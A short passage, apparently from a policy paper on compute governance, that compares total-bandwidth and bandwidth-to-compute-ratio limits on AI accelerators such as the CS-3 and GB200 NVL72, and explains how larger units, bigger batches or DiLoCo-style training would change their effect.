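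A limit on the ratio of bandwidth to computing power largely fixes F/B, so large and small units spend about the same share of their time waiting. A limit on total bandwidth fixes only B, so it slows the more powerful unit more. If both machines were limited to the CS-3's 300 GB/s, the CS-3 would be unaffected, but the NVL72 would spend 1.2 times as long sending gradients as computing.

A total therefore seems better for slowing the most powerful units, and a ratio for treating different designs alike. But a maker can lower its ratio by putting more chips inside the unit's edge. A GB200 GPU counted as a single package has 47.5 GB/s per 1,000 TPP, 19 times the figure for the whole rack. A limit of 3 GB/s per 1,000 TPP would give makers a strong reason to build larger racks.

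Developers also choose b. Processing ten times as many tokens between exchanges cuts the sending share to a tenth under either limit, although very large batches train a model less efficiently. Training for 100 steps before exchanging results, as in DiLoCo, affects the formula in the same way as making the batch 100 times larger. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use bandwidth limits only alongside measures that track or cap total computing power used over time, partly because inspectors would struggle to detect a job split into pieces.
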